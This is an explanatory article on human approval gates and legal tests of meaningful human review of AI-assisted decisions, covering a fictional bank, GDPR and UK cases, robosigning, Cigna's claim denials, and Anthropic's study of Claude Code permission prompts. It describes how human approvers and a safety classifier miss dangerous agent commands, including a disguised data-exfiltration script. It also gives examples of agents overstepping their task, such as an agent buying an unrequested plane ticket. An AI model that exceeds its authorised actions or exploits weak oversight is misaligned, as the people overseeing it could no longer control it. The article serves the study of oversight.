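# Human approval and responsibility for AI-assisted decisions in regulated settings

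## What is a human approval gate for?

A human approval gate is a point at which a process stops until an authorised person, the approver, approves or rejects the next step. Gates are older than computers. A company cheque that needs a second signature, for example, passes through one. They matter more now that banks, insurers, hospitals, drug makers and public bodies hand parts of their decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) and have a person give final approval. In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system supplies a recommendation, a draft or the action itself, and a person or organisation is answerable for the decision. Increasingly, the system is an agent, which takes actions through software tools, often many in a row, towards a goal that someone has set.

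Whether a human approver is useful depends on what the organisation wants the approver to do. In *Humans in the Loop*, a study of how the law uses people as a safeguard in automated systems, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticise policymakers for rarely specifying the person's role. They argue that without a stated role, nobody can tell whether adding the person has worked.

### A bank with 400 applications a day

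In an invented example, a bank's AI agent handles 400 loan applications a day. For each one, the agent gathers the documents, recommends approval or refusal, and drafts the letter to the applicant. It then waits for one of four credit officers to open the case, and sends the letter if she approves. The agent gets 5% of its recommendations wrong, or 20 a day. For example, it might misread a payslip and recommend refusing someone who could easily afford the loan. Large loans also need a manager's signature after the officer's. This is a sequential sign-off, in which two or more people must approve in a fixed order.

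The officers work eight hours each, which gives the bank 1,920 minutes of review time a day, or 4.8 minutes per application with no breaks or interruptions. Each officer sees 100 cases a day, of which five on average are wrong, and nothing on the screen shows which. If the officers approve everything, the bank sends 20 wrong letters a day, or about 5,000 in a working year, each with an approver's name attached.

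Every approval also has a scope, meaning the actions, objects, amounts and dates it covers. An officer's click is a one-off approval. It covers one letter to one applicant, and sending the letter uses it up. The bank could instead give a standing approval, which covers in advance a class of actions within stated limits, such as every loan below 2,000 euros to an existing customer.

### Stopping, watching and checking afterwards

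A gate differs from looser forms of oversight in what happens when the person does nothing. With a gate, if the bank's officers all go to lunch, the letters wait. Under monitoring with power to intervene, the agent would send each letter as soon as it was ready while an officer watched a screen with a stop button, so every letter would go out during lunch. Under review after the fact, an officer would check some of yesterday's letters this morning. She could correct a mistake and write again, but the applicant may already have gone to another lender.

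*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which surveys research papers and products built on large language models (LLMs), makes the same distinction. Of the kinds of human involvement it classifies, only approval at run time pauses the agent and leaves the decision to a person. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, distinguishes oversight during design, in real time and after the decision. It treats real-time oversight as the most consequential because the operator can still step in before the output takes effect.

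Product language blurs the line between approval and monitoring. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, recommends three tiers. Safe, reversible actions run freely. At a "soft gate", the agent acts, notifies the user and offers a way to undo the action. Only at a "hard gate", for irreversible or high-stakes actions, must the agent wait. A soft gate is therefore not an approval gate, because the action goes ahead without anyone approving it. The handbook puts sending an email in the soft tier, which suits a note to a colleague but not a letter refusing a mortgage. It also lets designers have the agent proceed with a safe default if the user doesn't respond within some minutes. If the default is to send, the message goes out without approval, and the gate has become monitoring.

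Real systems mix these arrangements. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes escalation triggers, under which an agent runs by itself until it meets a warning sign, such as sensitive data or low confidence, and then stops for a person. This gate depends on the system recognising its own hard cases. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes the tiers in OpenAI's agent, Operator: the user confirms actions with real-world consequences, must actively watch the agent on sensitive sites such as email, and cannot get it to do certain high-risk tasks. It also reports a common pattern across several companies' products, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents the facts to a person, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision.

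A process can wait for a person's approval and still leave her little to decide. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller et al., 2025) distinguishes a person who can only let a computation finish or halt it from one whose answer determines the result. With a route planner, a driver who can only accept or reject a single route has the first role, which the paper calls trivial monitoring, while a driver who picks from several routes has the second. The paper grants that a bare veto can still be crucial for safety. At the bank, the officer has only a veto if the reject button just stops the letter, but she makes the decision if she can turn a refusal into a loan.

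### Three purposes

A gate costs time, and an organisation may accept that cost for any of three reasons.

One purpose of a human approval gate is to catch errors. Crootof and her co-authors describe a Michigan state computer system that flagged people for unemployment fraud, charged them and began to seize their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a human reviewer took part, which is still a very high error rate. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure what the reviewers added, but it shows why people turn to approval gates after a scandal. Michigan promised to involve a person in every fraud determination.

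Another purpose is to authorise an act. Even if the bank's agent never made a mistake, its recommendation about an applicant would remain a recommendation until someone with the power to commit the bank's money approved it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the purpose of preventing unintended harm to aviation, and that of authorising consequential actions to the debate on autonomous weapons.

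The third purpose is to establish who answers for the decision afterwards, which requires a record. Traceability means being able to reconstruct from records how a decision was made, and attribution means linking it to the person or organisation that made or authorised it. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed design for an operating system on which agents would run, combines all three purposes in a single approval request. The request interrupts the risky action and lets a user or owner confirm that it matches what they intended. The system then logs the result, the person's name, the scope of the confirmation and the version of the policy in force. The log would not show whether the person had studied the case before responding.

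There are other reasons to involve a human. Crootof and her co-authors count nine roles, among them slowing a process down, protecting the dignity of the people it affects, and saving jobs (the "warm body" role). They suspect that many humans in the loop fill a "stand-in" role, showing that somebody has done something about the risks of automation.

### When a gate serves one purpose and fails the others

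People can sign off on decisions without checking them even when no AI is involved, as happened with foreclosures after the American housing crash. In 23 states and other jurisdictions, lenders had to go through a court to foreclose on a home. Typically an employee swore in an affidavit that the lender held the mortgage and that the borrower was behind on payments. Courts routinely ruled on these affidavits without a trial, so it mattered a great deal whether the employee had checked the facts. The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development examined five large mortgage companies. Its report, *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), calls what it found "robosigning", meaning that employees signed automatically, without reviewing the documents or verifying the facts.

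At one of the five, a team leader testified under oath that he signed 400 affidavits a day and up to 10,000 a month, according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). In an eight-hour day, that leaves 72 seconds for each. The fictional bank's four officers split the same daily number among them. At Bank of America, the ten busiest signers each signed between 31,000 and 78,000 documents over two years, and the company judged staff partly on volume. One manager there learned that she only had to find the sticky note reading "Sign Here", according to the HUD Office of Inspector General's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012). Quality control staff checked that the name stamps were straight and legible.

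Of the three purposes, the affidavits failed entirely at catching errors. At two of the companies, the sums that borrowers supposedly owed were unsupported or arithmetically wrong. The signers had authority on paper, but Wells Fargo and Chase gave employees titles such as vice president solely so that they could sign. Attribution worked better, at least at Ally, where the signature identified a man who could testify about the checks he had not done. But attribution also failed in a later case over bankruptcy filings. Consumerist's *Chase Hit With $50 Million Settlement Over Robosigned Mortgage Documents* (2015) reports that more than 25,000 notices in that case carried the names of former Chase employees or of people who had nothing to do with reviewing them.

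An approval gate can also serve one of its purposes without serving another. A credit officer who reviews a large loan carefully may catch an error but still lack the authority to release the money, which the bank reserves for the manager. Or a person may take the blame for a harm without having had any real chance to prevent it. Crootof and her co-authors adopt the term "liability sponge" for someone who bears the legal and moral consequences of a system she could not control. They think it may be legitimate to hold a person responsible if she had the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The bank's officers have the power, but it is debatable whether 4.8 minutes per file gives them enough time, and how many of the 20 daily errors people in their position would find.

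### Responsibility, accountability and liability

The question "Who answers?" combines three questions that can have different answers. Suppose the agent misreads a payslip and recommends refusal, an officer with plenty of time approves the recommendation without opening the file, and the applicant loses the house she was about to buy.

Responsibility concerns whom others can fairly blame. Here it is the officer, who could have looked and did not.

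Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. If the bank's supervisor asks why the applicant was refused, the head of lending has to explain and put things right, even though she never saw the file.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. If a court orders the bank to pay for the applicant's loss, the bank is liable.

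In this story, each falls on somebody. If the officer had had only 20 seconds and no access to the payslip, it would be unfair to blame her. There may be nobody else to blame fairly either, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The bank may still have to explain the decision and pay. In the foreclosure cases, too, the $25 billion settlement that the Justice Department and 49 state attorneys general announced in 2012 was with the five companies.

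### OpenAI's early proposals for agents

An older credit model gave the officer one recommendation per application, and nothing happened until she acted on it. An agent handling the same application pulls records, queries employers, updates files and sends letters, so one approval may have to cover many actions, some of them finished before she reviews them.

OpenAI addressed this problem in December 2023, when agents could do much less than they can today. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent for the ingredients of a Japanese cheesecake and discovers, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have built a more reliable model, the company running the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have made any purchases himself, and the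 airline could have insisted on human consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues therefore wanted at least one human entity, which could be a company, to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes.

They proposed requiring approval for actions too important to get wrong even rarely, such as a large irreversible payment. For other actions, they suggested keeping a ledger that the user can read later, and noted that actions reviewed only after the fact should be easier to reverse. They also suggested giving each running agent a unique identifier, comparable to a business registration, that could be traced to its user. A bank could require the identifier before dealing with somebody else's agent. They presented these ideas as a starting point with open questions, and tested none of them.

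Shavit and colleagues saw that a user who must approve many actions has to approve each one quickly, and they asked how to keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp". Casper and colleagues report that by 2026 the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity were both naming approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with answering many requests, as a core weakness of such controls. Shavit and colleagues mention a minimum review time as one remedy. At the fictional bank, a minimum of five minutes per application would take 2,000 minutes a day, which is more than the 1,920 minutes the four officers have.

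## When does the law count a person's review as real?

Under data protection law in the European Union and the United Kingdom, an organisation that lets software alone decide who gets a loan or a job may have to explain how the software works, hear the person's objections and have an employee look at the case again. Some fully automated decisions are illegal. Most of these duties don't apply if a person makes the decision, so an organisation has an incentive to have an employee simply click "approve". Courts and regulators therefore need a way to tell whether the employee really reviewed the case.

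If the agent openly refused the loan applicant at the fictional bank on its own, she could ask for a person to reconsider. She loses that right if an officer spends only ten seconds approving the refusal and the law accepts that as a human decision.

### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

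An organisation may still let software decide if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

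The word "solely" seems to exempt any process that involves a person, and almost every process does. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) narrowed this exemption in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders a score predicting whether somebody will repay. A lender had turned a woman down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what information it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions, not SCHUFA. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to court, and the German judges asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be a "decision".

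The CJEU held that it could, reading "decision" broadly enough to cover the result of a calculation about somebody's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score affected the woman significantly. When a lender draws strongly on a score, therefore, the agency that produces it has already made a decision under Article 22, and that decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. The CJEU called this a prohibition in principle, which holds whether or not the person invokes it.

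The judges were worried that if only the bank counted as making the decision, the applicant could be left without an explanation of the logic behind her score. SCHUFA would not owe her one, and the bank could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA reached the score.

The ruling leaves questions about human review open. The CJEU did not examine what any bank employee did with the score. It treated the legal decision as made before the employee saw the file. The reasoning also applies less well to a bank that runs its own AI agent. The judges tied their concern about circumvention to a case with three parties, and such a bank can't say that somebody else holds the explanation.

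Another difficulty is that a lender may follow a score in "almost all cases" either because its staff are lazy or because the score is good, and the rate of agreement alone is weak evidence of which. At the fictional bank, the agent is right 95% of the time, so a perfect officer would follow it in 95% of cases, while an officer who never opened a file would follow it in 100%.

### What Uber could not show

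Uber shut down the accounts of several drivers for alleged fraud, and the drivers argued that software had made the decision. Two Dutch courts examined the work of Uber's human reviewers and reached opposite conclusions.

The Amsterdam District Court sided with Uber in March 2021, finding "meaningful human intervention" in its decisions to deactivate accounts. The court relied on Uber's explanation of its process. According to the law firm De Clercq, Uber told the judges that its software only flagged possible fraud, that a specialised team then investigated each case using internal protocols and its own experience, and that two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account.

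On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown its human review to be much more than a purely symbolic act, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling. Two trained people reviewed each case and either could veto the outcome, which on paper was a stronger check than most. But *April 2023* reports that the reviewers belonged to a Risk team in Kraków, and nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side. The court also had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after the first warning and temporary block, then used those conversations to decide whether to make the block permanent. Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, also records that the court rejected Uber's reliance on a "human in the loop". The court also refused to let trade secrets justify withholding information that drivers needed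 to understand the decisions.

The two rulings seem to differ mostly over proof. The District Court accepted a description of the procedure, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the procedure had an effect. The Kraków team may have studied every file carefully, but Uber lost because it could not show this. A company in its position would need to keep such evidence from the start.

The same court ruled on the same day in a case about what Ola, a competitor of Uber, must disclose to its drivers. The District Court had earlier ordered Ola to explain the logic behind a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). On appeal, the drivers wanted to see their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", and to know how Ola allocated journeys. WageIndicator reports that the appeal judges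 found Ola had wrongly refused. The judges wanted drivers to get enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it, and they repeated that human control over decisions must be more than a token act. WageIndicator's summary doesn't describe a team of Ola reviewers comparable to Uber's, so the case is more useful for establishing what a driver can demand than how much review is enough.

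A driver's right to an explanation of an automated decision may depend on whether a person really reviewed it. Metikoš (2023), commenting on the April 2023 rulings, notes that scholars disagree about whether this right covers all automated decision-making or only decisions that fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. On the narrower reading, a company that can prove a real human review doesn't owe the driver this explanation.

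In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over automated decisions about drivers. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the case began with a complaint to the French regulator on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud or in temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber will appeal and that the only larger GDPR fine was Meta's, at 1.2 billion euros.

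The authority found no reviewers at all, so the fine doesn't show where the line falls between a weak review and a real one. The authority also treated a temporary suspension as a decision in itself, because a driver cannot earn anything while it lasts. On that reasoning, a company can't assume that software may block an account at once as long as a person looks at it later.

### The UK's definition

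The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

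The new articles also reverse the EU's default rule, under which software may not make significant decisions alone unless an exception applies. In the UK it may, unless the decision uses specially protected data, such as health records, without meeting one of the conditions in Article 22B, or the organisation relies on the legal basis called "recognised legitimate interest". When software does decide alone, Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. So a British bank that fails the test for human review has usually not broken the law by automating, but it does break the law if it denies applicants these safeguards because it wrongly believes its officers are deciding.

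Parliament did not define "meaningful". Article 22D lets the government decide by regulation, subject to Parliament's approval, whether a certain kind of case involves a person meaningfully. Ministers could therefore settle, for a whole category of cases, the question that the Amsterdam judges decided on the evidence.

For now, the most detailed answer comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it sets out what the human reviewer should do and be:

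- She assesses the decision at a point when her review can still affect the outcome.
- She is able to influence the outcome.
- She has the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
- She has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
- She takes into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants a person to review every decision the organisation makes about an individual. Spot checks fall short because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The review must also happen before the organisation applies the decision to anyone. Staff who designed the system don't count as reviewers, since they did their work long before the case arose, and neither do staff who only enter the data. The organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer took part.

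One of the ICO's examples shows that the standard for a meaningful review need not be high. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts the manager's review as meaningful, even though all the evidence against the employee came from the system.

The ICO's inquiry into recruitment software that scores job candidates for their "fit" found evidence against most employers' claim that the software merely supported decisions. The employers said that hiring managers looked at the scores and chose whom to take forward. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager can see each candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green rating. She is trained to review everybody, but she studies the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and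 glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the red candidates received a solely automated decision, even though the manager rejected them herself.

The same reviewer can therefore make human decisions about some people and automated decisions about others in a single session. The people who miss out on a human decision are those with low machine scores, who have the most to gain from one.

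The guidance is a consultation draft from March 2026, so the ICO could still change it. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) states that the guidance will feed into a statutory code of practice. In mid-November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decision-making as forthcoming.

The same Act contains two other versions of the test. When the police and other law enforcement bodies let software make a significant decision, they can sometimes skip the safeguards, for example to protect an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The Act therefore provides for review after the fact, which does not satisfy the ICO in ordinary cases.

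The threshold is much lower for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the outcome, so human involvement counts even if the person never uses that opportunity. By that standard, the man at Ally who signed 400 foreclosure affidavits a day was making human decisions, because he could have declined to sign any one of them.

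### Duties that remain when a person does decide

All of these tests classify decisions as automated or human, but an organisation whose decisions count as human may still follow the machine nearly all the time. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but the EDPS notes that they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS suggests that where staff rely heavily on recommendations, an organisation should presume that the system is operating by itself and supervise it accordingly. It offers this as advice on good practice, not as a reading of the law.

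In the UK, public bodies may already have a legal duty that applies to such cases. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, finds this duty in a 1970s dispute about schools, *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside Metropolitan Borough Council*. Tameside's newly elected council had decided to keep its selective grammar schools, so it had to choose pupils for them before the new school year. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The Education Secretary thought the council could not select pupils in time, considered its decision unreasonable, and ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to turn the grammar schools into comprehensives.

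Lord Diplock, one of the judges, examined whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister had not, because he knew about the teachers' threat but had never established whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

Huq argues that an official who relies on an AI recommendation has the same duty to inquire, and that she must inquire into the AI system as well as the case. If the recommendation materially influences her decision, she needs some basis for thinking that the system is reliable and suitable for the task. How much she must find out depends on the statute she acts under and how heavily she relies on the system. The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns local councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they can't explain where its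 key inputs came from or how good they are.

Suppose the fictional bank's officers worked for a council and decided on hardship loans. One officer reads the file and checks the applicant's payslip, but does not know that the agent is wrong in one case out of 20. On Huq's argument, her decision could be unlawful because she looked into the facts of the case but not into the agent.

The duty is weak because courts enforce it gently. The authority mainly chooses what inquiries to make, and judges step in only where no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Even if further inquiries would have been sensible, the authority breaches the duty only if the missing information was so central that deciding without it was irrational. Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental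 rights are at risk. Huq thinks judges can keep the standard, because the more an official depends on a system, the more central its reliability becomes to a rational decision. A 2019 Court of Appeal judgment, *Balajigari*, gives this view some support. It reaffirmed that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. Even so, a council with a plausible test report in its files would probably be hard to beat in court.

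The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR attaches consequences to the absence of a human. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, describes the overseer as someone who has the competence, training and authority for the job and can override the system. She writes that most global companies will have to comply by December 2027. A company subject to both laws could not drop its reviewers simply because applicants had consented to an automated decision under the GDPR.

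### The bank's officers under these tests

| Test | Who must review | With what power | With what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied it to Uber | Staff of the company, whose work it can prove | Enough for the review to be more than symbolic | The court looked for contact with the person affected |
| UK Article 22A, in the ICO's draft guidance | A trained person, in every individual case | Discretion and authority to alter the decision before it takes effect | The data behind the decision, and the system's logic and limits |
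| UK rule for the intelligence services | Any human being | An opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision | No requirement |
| *Tameside* duty, on Huq's argument | The public official who decides | The power that the statute gives her | The facts of the case, and whether the AI system is suitable and reliable |
| EU AI Act, as McClune describes it | A person with competence, training and authority | Power to override the system | Enough training for the job |

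None of these tests sets a minimum review time, so the officers' average of 4.8 minutes per application doesn't settle whether their reviews count. The officers' powers matter more. If an officer can only veto a decision, the bank would have trouble meeting the ICO's requirement that she be able to alter it. She also needs to see the payslip and have some idea of how the agent tends to misread payslips.

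After the Uber ruling, the bank would want figures on how often its officers change the agent's decisions. If the officers caught half of the agent's 5,000 or so errors a year, the log would record about 2,500 changed outcomes, and a log with no changes would look very bad. But if a better agent made only 100 errors a year, diligent officers would change at most 100 outcomes, so a low count would prove little either way. The bank would then have to rely on other evidence, such as which documents the officers opened and which applicants they telephoned.

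The bank should also look at how the officers divide their time. Suppose the agent recommends 240 loans and 160 refusals in a day. A bad loan costs the bank money, so the officers might well give each recommended loan seven minutes. That leaves 90 seconds for each refusal. The average is still 4.8 minutes, but the refused applicants are in much the same position as the red candidates in the ICO's case study.

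The standing approval for loans below 2,000 euros raises a different problem, which is whether a person or the agent makes the decision. The ICO distinguishes between software that applies a rule set by a person and software that makes its own assessment. A shop that chooses which payment cards to accept has made the decision, even if a machine rejects the others. Similarly, if every existing customer who asks for less than 2,000 euros gets the money, the person who wrote that rule has made the decision. But if the agent first assesses whether the customer is likely to repay, the agent makes the decision, and a manager's advance approval of all such loans is not a review of any individual case.

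Instead of proving that its reviews are real, the bank could concede that the agent decides, if the law allows this for its loans, and give applicants the right to contest the decision. The ICO tells employers that they may choose either route. If one in ten of the 160 refused applicants objected, the four officers would have 16 cases a day and two hours for each, which is enough time to ring an employer about a payslip. But applicants who didn't object would get no review, and few people would object to getting a loan that the agent should have refused.

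## How well do people review what AI systems propose?

A log of the decisions the bank's officers changed would include the errors they caught but not the ones they missed. To count missed errors, someone has to know in advance which cases are wrong. Researchers can do this by planting errors among a reviewer's cases, as Anthropic did with its coding agent, Claude Code.

Claude Code writes software by running commands on a programmer's computer, such as commands to edit a file, delete a folder or send code to a server. In manual mode, it waits for the user's approval before running a command, so each permission prompt is a small approval gate. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for many subscribers. In this mode, a classifier checks each command, blocks those it rates as dangerous and lets the rest run without anyone's approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default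 in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment the company ran before the change.

### One dangerous command per session

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

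Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. It missed the other 116, and testers refused only six of those, or about 5%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but so might differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

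The testers may also have been less careful than programmers at work, because the code was not theirs and they could reasonably assume that nothing they approved in a test environment would hurt anybody. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have made the task easier than real reviewing.

Anthropic was also promoting its own product, and it has a commercial reason to want fewer prompts, since it says that customers on its business plans who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Given the 13.6% figure, that advice makes sense only if people review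 a few important requests much better than they review a stream of routine ones.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

In everyday use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this suggests that many users approve by reflex. The testers' results support this, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence because most prompts are harmless. A high rate of agreement is similarly weak evidence about lenders that nearly always follow a credit score.

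Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse those 10 and approve the other 99.9%, which is more than real users approve. Users who approve 97% refuse 300 prompts, which might include all of the dangerous ones or none. Researchers can't tell which from the approval rate, but they can find out by planting dangerous commands in an experiment.

An approval rate is more informative when the error rate is known and fairly high. If the fictional bank's officers approved 97% of the agent's recommendations, they would refuse only 12 a day. The agent makes 20 errors a day, so the officers would miss at least eight of them even if every refusal were justified.

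Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. But a user can reject a plan simply because she wants the software built another way, so the figure doesn't show that she would notice a dangerous step. Plans are probably also easier to judge than commands, since she can compare a plan with what she wanted but has to work out what a command will do.

According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or told the tool to stop asking permission for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

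The company also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they are a poor guide to how common such harm is overall. Users also chose their own mode, and if they preferred manual approval for riskier work, that could explain some of the gap.

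### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

People did far better in a browser game where players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, published on scalex.dev by the game's creator, analyses about 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 runs. Mean accuracy was 66.3%.

Players missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk. They missed 35% of the commands that overstepped the agent's task, for example by opening a file of passwords. The threat they missed most often was "npm run analyze", which 64.7% of players approved. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", so players had to read more than the command itself to catch the threat. The agent's history log, just above the prompt, showed that the script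 would send data to an outside server.

Players also blocked many safe commands. They refused a routine instruction to clear out old build files 45% of the time. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. A bank officer could likewise catch every wrong refusal by overturning every refusal, but would then approve many bad loans.

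The author says this was a game, not an academic study. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew they were looking for threats. Anthropic's testers had no such warning, and each saw one dangerous command among possibly dozens of ordinary ones. These differences probably explain much of the gap between 66.3% and 13.6%, though the commands and the people also differed.

The bank falls between the two, with one wrong recommendation in 20. If its officers caught errors at the testers' rate, they would find about three of the day's 20 errors, and 17 wrong letters would go out. At the rate for testers who had already seen 50 prompts, they would find one. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate for a real bank. Credit officers know their work, are responsible for the results, and have 4.8 minutes for each file.

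### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how the American health insurer Cigna denied some claims. Cigna had a list, called PxDx, of which diagnoses it accepted for particular tests and procedures. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and a company doctor signed the denials. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

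According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The man who signed Ally's foreclosure affidavits had 60 times as long for each one. Former employees said that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims.

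A doctor who spent so little time on each case could not have caught an error, but the time per case does not show how many denials were wrong. The former Cigna executive who developed the system told ProPublica that it cheaply identified claims the company had a right to deny. Cigna wrongly denied one patient's claim for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal, and the patient won only when an outside reviewer examined his records, seven months after the test. Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal PxDx denials, so appeals would have corrected few mistakes.

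Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings. In a later statement, quoted in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025), the company added that PxDx review happens only after treatment, that most patients pay nothing extra even if Cigna denies the claim, and that PxDx "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". Matching claims against a list is much simpler than what the bank's agent does, but the doctor, like the credit officer, signs a refusal that software has prepared.

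Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its PxDx algorithm satisfied this because doctors controlled it. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd rejected the view that a plan with this wording lets an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, on the patients' account, doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

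At that stage of a case, a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. Three of the six plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx because they did not rebut Cigna's evidence that it had never used PxDx on their bills. The court dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits. It let the other three plaintiffs proceed with two claims, one for breach of Cigna's duties in running the plans and one under California's unfair competition law. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' benefit claims had broken the federal law on employee benefits.

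The case has not reached trial. In August 2026 the two sides were still taking evidence from witnesses, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the suit could cover other Cigna customers as a class. A similar suit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

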